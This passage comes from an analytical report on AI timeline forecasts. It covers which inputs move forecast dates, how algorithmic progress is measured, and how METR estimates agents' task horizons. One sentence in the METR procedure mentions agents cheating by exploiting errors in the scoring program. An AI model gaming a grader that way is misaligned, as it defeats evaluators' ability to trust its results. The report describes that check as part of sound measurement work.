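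The effect of d is large because the model extrapolates over many doublings. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, estimates that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of about 130 years. At 2,000 hours per working year, that is 18 doublings from a horizon of one hour. If the first doubling takes x OOMs, all 18 take 18x OOMs when d is 1. When d is 0.9, they take only 8.5x, because each doubling takes 10% fewer OOMs than the one before, and the last takes about a sixth as many as the first.

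On Lifland's settings, changing this factor alone moves the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to Thomas Kwa's research note for METR. Kokotajlo gets 2035 on his own settings when the factor is exactly 1, which means each doubling is as hard as the last. A reader replying to titotal, a blogger who had analysed the group's earlier model, set the factor to 1 on the model's website and got 2042. The model also accepts values above 1, which can delay the date indefinitely, so 2049 is not an upper limit.

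The 2035 and 2042 results are seven years apart even though they use the same factor, so knowing the factor perfectly would still leave large disagreements about the other inputs. One of these is the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, which Kokotajlo considers both important and subjective. The developers chose the five most influential of the model's 33 inputs, for both timelines and takeoff, as the main sliders on the website.

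The growth factor also affects how much AI helps researchers before the Automated Coder arrives. The model estimates the share of coding tasks that AI can do by drawing a curve between two points, today's coding uplift and 100% automation at the Automated Coder. If the Automated Coder requires more effective compute, the curve rises more slowly and AI contributes less to research in the meantime. Growth in physical compute also slows around 2030, so each extra order of magnitude takes longer than it would today.

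When AI Futures Project rebuilt its whole model in December 2025, its forecast date moved by three to five years, much less than the 21-year range produced by varying the growth factor. But converting that range into years per standard deviation requires a probability distribution for the factor, and a forecaster who considers values near 1 very unlikely would learn less from measuring the factor.

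Kwa thinks the model is too sensitive to time horizon, because the definition of a horizon is too vague for the data to determine the growth factor. He expects uplift measurements to narrow the forecast more, although the model's developers are less sure.

### How quickly capability becomes automation

Kwa's own model leaves out time horizons and assumes none of the speed-up in progress that a growth factor below 1 implies. To test it, Kwa set one input to each of a range of values, sampled all the others from their distributions, and recorded the median year in which AI can do 99% of AI research and development. The numerator of the Sobol index uses a similar quantity, the average date given X, where Kwa used the median.

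Two inputs affect the result most. The first is the diminishing-returns exponent β. Setting it to 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the median date from 2032 to 2034. The second is 1/v, which is higher when AI needs a larger increase in effective compute to automate more tasks. Within its range of 1.5 to 4.2, the median date reaches 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. At that value, raising automation from 50% to 73% takes 37 times as much effective compute.

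The automation equation shows why 1/v matters so much. The ratio of automated to non-automated tasks has to rise about 165-fold, so the distance in OOMs is

D = log₁₀(165) × (1/v) = 2.2 × (1/v)

This gives 3.3 OOMs at the low end of the range and 9.3 at the high end. At his starting growth rate of 1.11 OOMs a year, the milestone would arrive between early 2029 and mid-2034. The full model gives later dates when automation is slow. With 1/v at 3.6, it gives 2036, while the simple calculation gives 2033, mainly because the simple calculation ignores the slowdown in compute growth after 2029.

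Kwa's estimate of current automation affects the date less than 1/v does. With 1/v at its midpoint, going from the low end of his range (25%) to the high end (50%) shortens the distance from 7.0 to 5.7 OOMs and moves the date by little more than a year. If both inputs are most likely to be in the middle of their ranges, a change of one standard deviation moves the date by about 1.1 years for 1/v and about three months for current automation. Perfect knowledge of 1/v would therefore remove almost 20 times as much variance in the date as perfect knowledge of current automation.

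The share of research output that depends on labour rather than compute also has little effect, even though economists disagree about such shares. Kwa attributes this to labour and compute both increasing quickly, which makes progress fast whichever one matters more. On his inputs, human labour doubles each year until 2029 while compute grows 2.6x. Their weighted average growth is 0.40 orders of magnitude a year if labour's share is 12%, and 0.38 if it is 35%. Automation narrows the difference further by increasing the labour available for each remaining task.

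These results depend on rough guesses. Kwa chose the ranges by looking at other models and asking around, and spent about 15 hours on the project. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. His own analysis supports that date with little margin, because slow automation alone can move the median into 2036, although dates after 2036 would also require a high β. The result that 1/v matters more than current automation is more robust, because it follows from the long extrapolation to 99%.

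### Why the rankings differ

The table lists the inputs for which analysts have published an effect on the forecast date. Each row shows a different kind of change, so a larger shift in the date does not necessarily mean the input matters more.

| Model | Milestone | Influential input | Shift in the date | What researchers could observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | 100% of cognitive tasks | Compute requirement, together with the FLOP gap | From 2038 to 2050 for 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP | Share of tasks AI can do at different levels of training compute |
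| Full Takeoff Model | 100% of cognitive tasks | Rate of software progress | 2 to 5 years earlier with faster progress | Compute needed for the same performance each year |
| Full Takeoff Model | 100% of cognitive tasks | Longer thinking in place of training | About 5 years earlier | Performance of the same AI with more time to think |
| Full Takeoff Model, rerun | 100% of cognitive tasks | Growth of effective compute | From 2040 to late 2034 for 12x instead of 2.5x a year | Training compute and algorithmic efficiency |
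| AI Futures Model | Automated Coder | Doubling difficulty growth factor | From 2028 to 2049 on Lifland's settings | Effective compute needed for successive doublings of the time horizon |
| Direct Approach | Transformative AI | Length of text that must pass as human | From 2033 to 2057 for ten times the length | Whether AI that passes the test can also do the research |
| Direct Approach | Transformative AI | Slowdown factor of human judges | From 2033 to 2039 or 2076 | Text that human judges need compared with an ideal judge |
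| Kwa's model | 99% of AI research and development | Speed at which capability becomes automation | From 2032 into 2036 if 1/v is above 3.6 | Uplift from successive generations of AI |
| Kwa's model | 99% of AI research and development | Diminishing-returns exponent | From 2032 to 2034 at 0.9 | Research effort and efficiency gains over several years |

Some of the differences between the lists are only in terminology. The returns to software research in Davidson's list and Kwa's β describe the same relationship. If software efficiency grows at a rate of R × S^(−β), each doubling of cumulative research produces 1/β doublings of efficiency, so Kwa's range for β of 0.3 to 1 corresponds to 1 to 3.3 doublings. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calculates raw values of 2.5 to 7 from four data sources, then reduces them to between about 1 and 2 because past gains may have come partly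 from one-off improvements and growing hardware budgets. The two modellers' estimates therefore overlap, although they started from different evidence.

A more important difference is the width of the ranges. The compute requirement tops Davidson's list, and his three scenarios for it span 6 OOMs. The closest equivalent in Kwa's model is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. Kwa bases this on current automation, so it lies between 0 and 1.4 OOMs above the AI of January 2026 when 1/v is at its midpoint. The requirement is not near the top of Kwa's list largely because he is much less uncertain about it. A forecaster who thinks current AI does less real research than Kwa assumes would widen the range, which would make the input matter more.

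The analysts also held different assumptions fixed. Kwa assumes that automation rises with effective compute along a fixed type of curve, so his analysis has no equivalent of the doubling difficulty growth factor. The AI Futures Model varies that factor but uses a particular horizon as the sign of an Automated Coder. The Direct Approach uses the length of text in a similar way.

The models also differ in whether AI speeds up research. In the Direct Approach it does not, so each additional OOM takes longer to achieve as spending and algorithms approach their limits. Epoch AI notes that models of this kind can overstate the likelihood of very long timelines. In the other models in the table, AI contributes to research before it reaches the milestone, so a higher requirement usually delays the milestone by fewer years. But this feedback also makes the date more sensitive to anything that determines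 how soon AI starts to help, which partly explains the growth factor's large effect.

### The step from capability to automation

Despite these differences, the most influential inputs mostly concern how much capability AI needs to replace people at real work. Every model measures capability in a way researchers can track, such as effective compute, time horizon or the quality of text, but the level needed has to be estimated. Davidson uses a requirement and a FLOP gap, Lifland a horizon of about 130 years, Kwa a value for v, and Epoch AI a length of text. These estimates rely heavily on judgement, and changing them usually changes the forecast date the most.

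This is the weakest step in the forecasts, partly because researchers have no established way to measure its result, the percentage of tasks AI can perform. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* weights tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020, but he acknowledges that researchers could not yet easily measure such percentages. A test score may rise quickly while organisations still find that AI needs too much supervision to take over the task.

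The effect of automation on the amount of work done is also uncertain. Kwa deliberately assumes the minimum effect, in which human tasks remain a complete bottleneck and automating half of the tasks only doubles the work done. Under Davidson's best guess, automating half could increase it up to eightfold if AI does its tasks in very large quantities. With 75% of tasks automated, the range is 4x to 64x. Forecasters who agree on the share of tasks that AI can do could therefore still expect very different speeds of research.

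Kwa names two main uncertainties behind timelines: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how effective compute relates to the percentage of real tasks that AI can automate. Better data on algorithmic progress have already changed forecasts, as the rerun of the Full Takeoff Model shows. The link between effective compute and automation is harder to check against history. Kwa considered testing his model on the years before 2026 but thought it probably infeasible, because AI had automated very little AI research before 2025. With so few earlier data points, each new measurement of how much work successive AI systems can automate should be unusually informative, provided researchers use the same tasks and methods each time.

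## Measuring the rate of algorithmic progress

The rate of algorithmic progress is the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. At 3x a year, a developer can match this year's AI next year with a third of the training compute. Researchers disagree widely about the rate. The estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* range from 1.1x to 300x a year, including error bars. They cover pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text.

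Some researchers estimate the rate of algorithmic progress by fitting equations to the results of many published models. Others retrain old and new algorithms under the same conditions, or infer the rate from benchmark scores.

### Fitting scaling laws to published models

A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. To measure algorithmic progress, researchers add terms to this equation that let efficiency improve over time, then fit all its terms together to published results. The time terms show how quickly the compute needed to reach a given error fell.

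*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It is equivalent to progress of 2.8x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x, and is the source of the familiar "3x a year" figure.

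The main problem is that compute and algorithms improved together. If the developers with the largest budgets also had the best algorithms, researchers cannot tell from the data how much each contributed. The 2024 fit avoided this by assuming that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, now calls that assumption clearly false. He reports an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that algorithmic progress might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

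A simpler method is to pick one level of performance and track the least compute that any model used to reach it. This requires no scaling law, but few models fall near any one level, and lines fitted to a handful of points have given rates as implausible as 30,000x a year. Comparing two individual models can give a more believable rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Ho estimates that this difference corresponds to algorithmic progress of 2-5x a year.

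### Retraining old and new algorithms

Researchers can separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more compute by training models themselves. They train models with an old and a new algorithm at several compute budgets, then calculate how much less compute the new one needs to reach the same performance.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested innovations from the period that the 2024 study covered. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and switched individual components back to older versions. Most components improved efficiency by less than 2x. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7x improvement over the LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, but the measured improvement was only 7.9x. Multiplying separately measured gains can therefore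 overstate progress considerably.

They then compared how LSTMs and transformers improve with more compute. The LSTM needed 7.9x as much compute as the transformer to reach a lenient error threshold and 29x as much to reach a stricter one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers made training 352x more efficient. A better balance between model size and training data contributed another 3.7x, and everything else together 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20x, or about 1.3x a year.

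The 2.1x figure depends on a long extrapolation. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below 2023 compute budgets. The experiments also left out improvements in training data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different pairings of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because error rates on different texts are not comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

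Together, the 2025 recipe and data were about 15x more efficient than those of 2019, a gain of 1.57x a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44x, so the two overlap substantially when measured in compute, as the gains from the transformer components did. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding their effects explains 88% of the variance in test scores.

The rate may be different at the frontier. Some innovations mainly help large models, and others make large training runs possible without saving any compute in small ones. But careful data filtering may help small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic data, which AI companies use widely.

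### Inferring efficiency from benchmark scores

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, using the values that best fit the scores. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability.

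The next step relates a model's capability to its training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

To estimate k, the researchers needed models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. They had enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a rate of algorithmic progress of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6x a year, with a full range of 1x to 50x. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9x a year.

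The result is very sensitive to k. Using only the Llama 2 family gives 4x a year, while using only Llama 3.1 gives 20x. A lower k means that compute explains less of the observed improvement and algorithms explain more. It also means that matching a given algorithmic improvement would take more compute.

A rough calculation shows that estimates of algorithmic progress are sensitive to small errors in k. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. If algorithms contributed 0.297 of that, compute contributed 0.253, which corresponds to compute growth of 4.5x a year. With the same growth in capability and compute, a k 10% lower would imply algorithmic progress of 8.4x a year, and a k 10% higher would imply 4.3x. Twelve models are a very small sample for estimating such an important number, so testing more families with known training compute would be a cheap improvement.

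### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as progress. Catching up with an existing AI system is easier than building the first one, because developers know that the goal is achievable and can often learn from the leader's outputs. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which had to exist first.

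The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated in December 2025 that catch-up progress is 16x to 60x a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts published estimates between 3x and 60x, with the same upper figure. Catch-up rates help predict how soon other developers could reproduce a dangerous system. Forecasting the first Automated Coder requires the rate at the frontier, where nobody has a better model to copy. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 6x estimate for a similar reason.

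Scale is another source of disagreement. If an innovation reduces the compute needed by 8x at a small budget and 29x at a larger one, developers who keep increasing their budgets will appear to make algorithmic progress even if they invent nothing new. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of growing transformers that all use the same efficient design, mixture-of-experts. The models' efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about 2x, which is zero yearly growth.

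If many algorithmic gains depend on scale, slower compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress. Most forecasting models treat the two as separate, so forecasters who reduce only compute growth would expect AI too early.

Studies also differ in how they treat data and post-training (everything developers do to a model after pretraining). The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues held data constant, while the benchmark method counts any improvement that raises scores. Progress from better data might also end sooner, because filtering can improve a fixed stock of web text only so much. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* predicts that developers will run out of data between 2028 and 2031 and that progress will then slow.

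Post-training is harder to include because companies rarely publish how much compute they spend on it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a 10x increase in pretraining compute. But these models need more compute each time they are used, so a measure of training efficiency alone overstates the saving.

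Estimates that agree may still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources that all give a halving time of six to eight months, but two concern the compute needed to train a model and the third concerns the compute needed to run one. Kwa's model for METR assumes that both kinds of efficiency improve at the same rate, 5x a year. The agreement between the three sources is weak evidence for that assumption.

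Ho reviewed the evidence in a piece for Epoch AI, and his best guess was that algorithmic progress, including post-training, is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He says the guess might change from day to day. The controlled experiments give much lower figures, but they omit post-training and involve small models, so they do not rule out a rate near 10x at the frontier.

### How much the disagreement moves a forecast

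Suppose physical training compute grows 3x a year, or 0.48 OOMs, and a milestone is 4 OOMs of effective compute away. The table shows how long the wait would be at different rates of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic progress | Basis | Effective compute, OOMs a year | Years to cross 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57x a year | Retraining with public recipes and data | 0.67 | 5.9 |
| 3x a year | Scaling laws fitted to published models | 0.95 | 4.2 |
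| 6x a year | Benchmark scores | 1.26 | 3.2 |
| 16x a year | Low end for catch-up progress | 1.68 | 2.4 |

Raising the rate of algorithmic progress from 3x to 16x shortens the wait by less than two years, because compute growth is the same in both cases. The effect is much larger if the compute requirement is defined in terms of old algorithms, as in the Full Takeoff Model, because the rate then determines both how fast developers are progressing and how much progress they have already made.

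Suppose the requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so this example assumes that the largest run in 2026 uses 10²⁷. Without better algorithms, 9 OOMs would remain. Six years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year removes 2.9 of those, and the remaining 6.1 take 6.4 years. At 6x a year, 4.3 OOMs remain and take 3.5 years. At 16x, 1.8 OOMs remain and take about a year. The range from 3x to 16x therefore moves the date by more than five years, compared with less than two in the table.

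A model calibrated on a trend in capability avoids most of this error. Suppose a milestone is 2 units above today's frontier on the benchmark scale and capability keeps rising by 0.55 units a year, so the milestone is reached in 3.6 years. A modeller who assumes 3x algorithmic progress a year calculates that effective compute grows by 0.95 OOMs a year. Each unit of capability then takes 1.7 OOMs, and the milestone is 3.5 OOMs away. A modeller who assumes 16x puts the milestone 6.1 OOMs away, but also expects effective compute to grow by 1.68 OOMs a year. Both get 3.6 years, because the error changes the effective compute required and its annual growth by the same factor.

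The AI Futures Model has some of this protection because it relates past time horizons to effective compute, but only while compute and algorithms keep contributing in their past proportions. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stopped growing, algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The same milestone would then take 6.7 years, with a range of 4 to 20. Forecasters who expect compute growth to slow around 2030 therefore need to know how much of the trend comes from algorithms.

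### Estimating the diminishing-returns exponent

The current rate of progress does not reveal how it will respond to more research. That depends on the diminishing-returns exponent β. To estimate it, researchers need one series for research input, usually the number of researchers, and another for efficiency. If both have grown at steady rates,

β = growth rate of research input / growth rate of efficiency

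with both rates on a log scale. Most studies report the inverse, r, the returns to software research. If AI does all the research and compute stays fixed, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates from staff numbers that research input at leading AI companies grows about 2.4x a year. It also pools four estimates of efficiency growth, including a 3.2x yearly fall in the compute needed to run open models at a fixed score on a science test, and a figure of only 1.09x for innovations whose benefits do not depend on scale. The pooled rate is 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. Research input therefore doubles 1.24 times a year and efficiency 1.33 times, so r, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of research input, is 1.07.

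The 95% interval for r is 0.45 to 2.52, so the data cannot show whether progress would speed up or slow down. The two series also cover different periods. Most of the growth in staff has occurred since late 2022, while the data on running costs are from April 2024 to November 2025.

Older fields have longer records. In a 2024 survey of methods for estimating idea production, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho obtained an r of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, according to Tadepalli. The same survey gave about 1.4 for computer vision, and Forethought used that value as the starting point for its own estimate:

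1. It doubled r to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes AI more capable.
2. It raised r to 4 to include improvements in post-training.
3. It lowered r to 3, because past researchers benefited from growing compute for experiments.
4. It lowered r to 1.7, because a method that controls better for growing hardware gives a doubling time of 16 months instead of 9.
5. It lowered r to 1.2, because returns will probably worsen as software approaches its limits.

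The final value of r is close to the starting one only because large adjustments happen to cancel out. Most of these adjustments are judgements, and leaving out either of the first two would have put r below 1. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The table converts these estimates into β. It also includes two estimates from a 2025 article by Ho and Whitfill, as reported by Tadepalli. The conversion is approximate because the studies measure research input differently.

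| Estimate | Field | r (range) | β (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.9) |
| Forethought | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 0.8 (0.3 to 2.5) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 0.8 (0.5 to 1.4) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9) |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | 0.9 (0.4 to 2.2) |

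Kwa's range for β stops at 1, but four of these five ranges go higher. β is already one of the two most influential inputs in his model, and a wider range would probably make it look even more important.

The exponent β is also closely tied to the rate of algorithmic progress. At the midpoints of Kwa's other ranges, and ignoring automation, research output grows about 2.2x a year. If efficiency grows 5x a year and both rates have been steady, β is about 0.5. With efficiency growth of 3x, β is 0.73, and with 16x it is 0.29. Slower measured progress therefore delays the forecast in two ways, because developers are improving efficiency more slowly now and will also gain less from additional research. Kwa assumes a single rate of 5x a year and gives a range only for β, so his sensitivity analysis does not show this connection.

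Tadepalli's own sensitivity analysis supports a similar conclusion, although it models whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more compute or human researchers, rather than a date. Progress could keep accelerating in 49% of his simulations. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in that outcome, compared with 11% for the growth of research input.

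More years of steady growth would do little to narrow β. If research input doubles every year while efficiency triples, a β of 0.63 fits the data perfectly, but so does a model in which efficiency triples every year regardless of how many people work on it. To tell these apart, researchers need cases where the growth of research input changed, such as a company that suddenly expanded one team or a subfield that lost its funding. The most useful records would be AI companies' logs of researcher hours, compute for experiments and the efficiency gain from each project. With compute recorded separately, researchers could also estimate how much of the past gains came from larger experiments, a share Forethought had to guess.

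### The precision researchers could reach

Statistical error is already a minor part of the problem. Patel and Han report a range of only 1.49x to 1.65x around their yearly rate, and the 2024 scaling-law study has a 95% interval of 1.8x to 5.3x. But the two studies' central estimates differ by a factor of 1.8, and neither covers all the improvements at the frontier. More runs of the same kind would mostly reduce statistical error.

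A realistic goal is to measure the frontier rate with a standard deviation of a factor of two, or 0.30 OOMs. Ho's 80% interval of 2x to 50x corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.55 OOMs, so by the formula for noisy measurements, this measurement would remove 77% of the variance in the logarithm of the rate. If it confirmed his best guess of 10x, the 80% interval would shrink to about 4.6x to 22x. With physical compute growing 3x a year, crossing 4 OOMs would then take between 2.2 and 3.5 years, instead of between 1.8 and 5.1.

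The most useful experiment would be to repeat Patel and Han's comparison at larger scales, up to about 10²² FLOP, and add post-training. Each of the largest runs would need a thousand times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest, but less than a ten-thousandth as much as a frontier training run. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate to a similar scale, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Researchers could pair each recipe with data from the same year instead of testing every combination. They could train every second year's pair at four scales from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP and score each model before and after the same post-training. Applying older and newer post-training methods to one of the models would show how much those methods have improved.

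If the yearly gain rose from about 1.6x at 10¹⁹ FLOP to 3x or more at 10²², forecasters who assume slower compute growth would have good reason to assume slower algorithmic progress too. If it stayed near 1.6x, the higher published estimates would have to come mainly from post-training, synthetic data, companies' unpublished methods or errors in the statistics. Only the companies could check whether their unpublished methods explain the difference, by running the same comparison on their own past recipes and releasing the yearly gain.

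## Measuring the growth of agents' task horizons

Besides the rate of algorithmic progress, forecasters need to know what AI can do with more effective compute. The AI Futures Model bases this on METR's time horizon measurements. To turn those measurements into a date for the Automated Coder, a forecaster needs the horizon's current doubling time, a view on whether later doublings will be easier, and the horizon at which AI could replace a whole coding staff.

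### How METR estimates a horizon

Thomas Kwa and others at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the first set of tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

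1. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can produce.
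3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, for instance by exploiting an error in the scoring program, and rescore them.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

If t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

where s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, and it reaches 80% at a length of h / 4^(1/s). For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which implies an s of about 0.58.

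When the curve is this flat, a small error in the success rate produces a large error in the estimated horizon. If the true success rate at the estimated horizon were 55% instead of 50%, the true horizon would be about 40% longer.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. It also averages over very uneven abilities. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's earlier set of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

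### The measured trend

METR (2026) re-estimated its series in January with a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The first five rows of the table come from that release. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. It added the last two systems separately. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

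| AI system | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

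METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so the last row is close to a lower bound. The doubling time depends on the period and on the tasks:

| Period | Doubling time, earlier tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9x |
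| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

When METR changed its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth. Estimated task horizons fell by 35% for one version of GPT-4 and 57% for another, but rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it chose them without rigid selection criteria.

The doubling time is nevertheless much better known than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them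 by 28% to 47%. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, all the horizons shift together and the slope of the trend stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

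Doubling times may be shorter for recent periods because doublings are getting easier, but there are other possible explanations. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. It finds that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best systems passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their horizons would have risen quickly even if their underlying ability had improved steadily. That would be a one-off gain and no reason to expect easier doublings in the future.

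The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates that task horizons have recently grown about 10x a year and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers) makes up a sizable share of compute spending. Developers can increase spending on this training very quickly while it is a small share of the total, but once the share is large, it can only grow about as fast as total spending.

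METR updated its measurements again in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should raise the 16-hour ceiling, but the horizons will then depend more on estimates of how long the tasks take people.

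### From a horizon to a date

Forecasters disagree most about the horizon needed for an Automated Coder. At 80% success, Kokotajlo has assumed one working year since April 2026, while Kwa cites Lifland's median as about 125 years. A requirement longer than a career makes sense only as a level of difficulty on METR's scale. Such a long requirement allows for AI that can complete year-long benchmark tasks but still can't replace a team on a real project.

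Suppose the 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, it doubles every 4 months, and a working year has 2,000 hours. The horizon then reaches one working year after log₂(2,000 / 3.1), or 9.3, doublings and 125 working years after 16.3. The table compares steady doubling with accelerating growth, in which each doubling takes 8% less time than the last (a growth factor d of 0.92).

| | One year required | 125 years required |
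|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4 months | 37 months | 65 months |
| Each doubling is 8% shorter than the last | 27 months | 37 months |

This simplifies the AI Futures Model, in which doublings depend on effective compute rather than on months.

How much the requirement matters depends strongly on the growth factor, and vice versa. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's requirements are seven doublings apart, which take 28 months if doubling is steady but only 10 if doublings get easier. Easier doublings shorten the time to a one-year horizon by 10 months and to a 125-year horizon by 28. If all four combinations are equally likely, the variance of the arrival time is about 200 months², and learning either input exactly removes about 45% of it. The growth factor can matter much more in the full model, where varying it moves Lifland's forecast from 2028 to 2049.

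The starting horizon matters much less. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview from METR's chart. Starting at 4 hours instead of 3.1 would make the dates projected under steady doubling only about six weeks earlier.

Uncertainty about the present doubling time has an intermediate effect on forecasts. METR estimates that the doubling time since 2023 has been between 107 and 161 days. If doubling continues at a steady rate within that range, agents would reach a one-year task horizon in 33 to 49 months and a 125-year horizon in 57 to 86 months. If the range is a 95% interval, a change of one standard deviation in the doubling time moves the first date by about 4 months and the second by about 7.

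### Whether doublings get easier

In the example, the two curves stay close together for more than a year:

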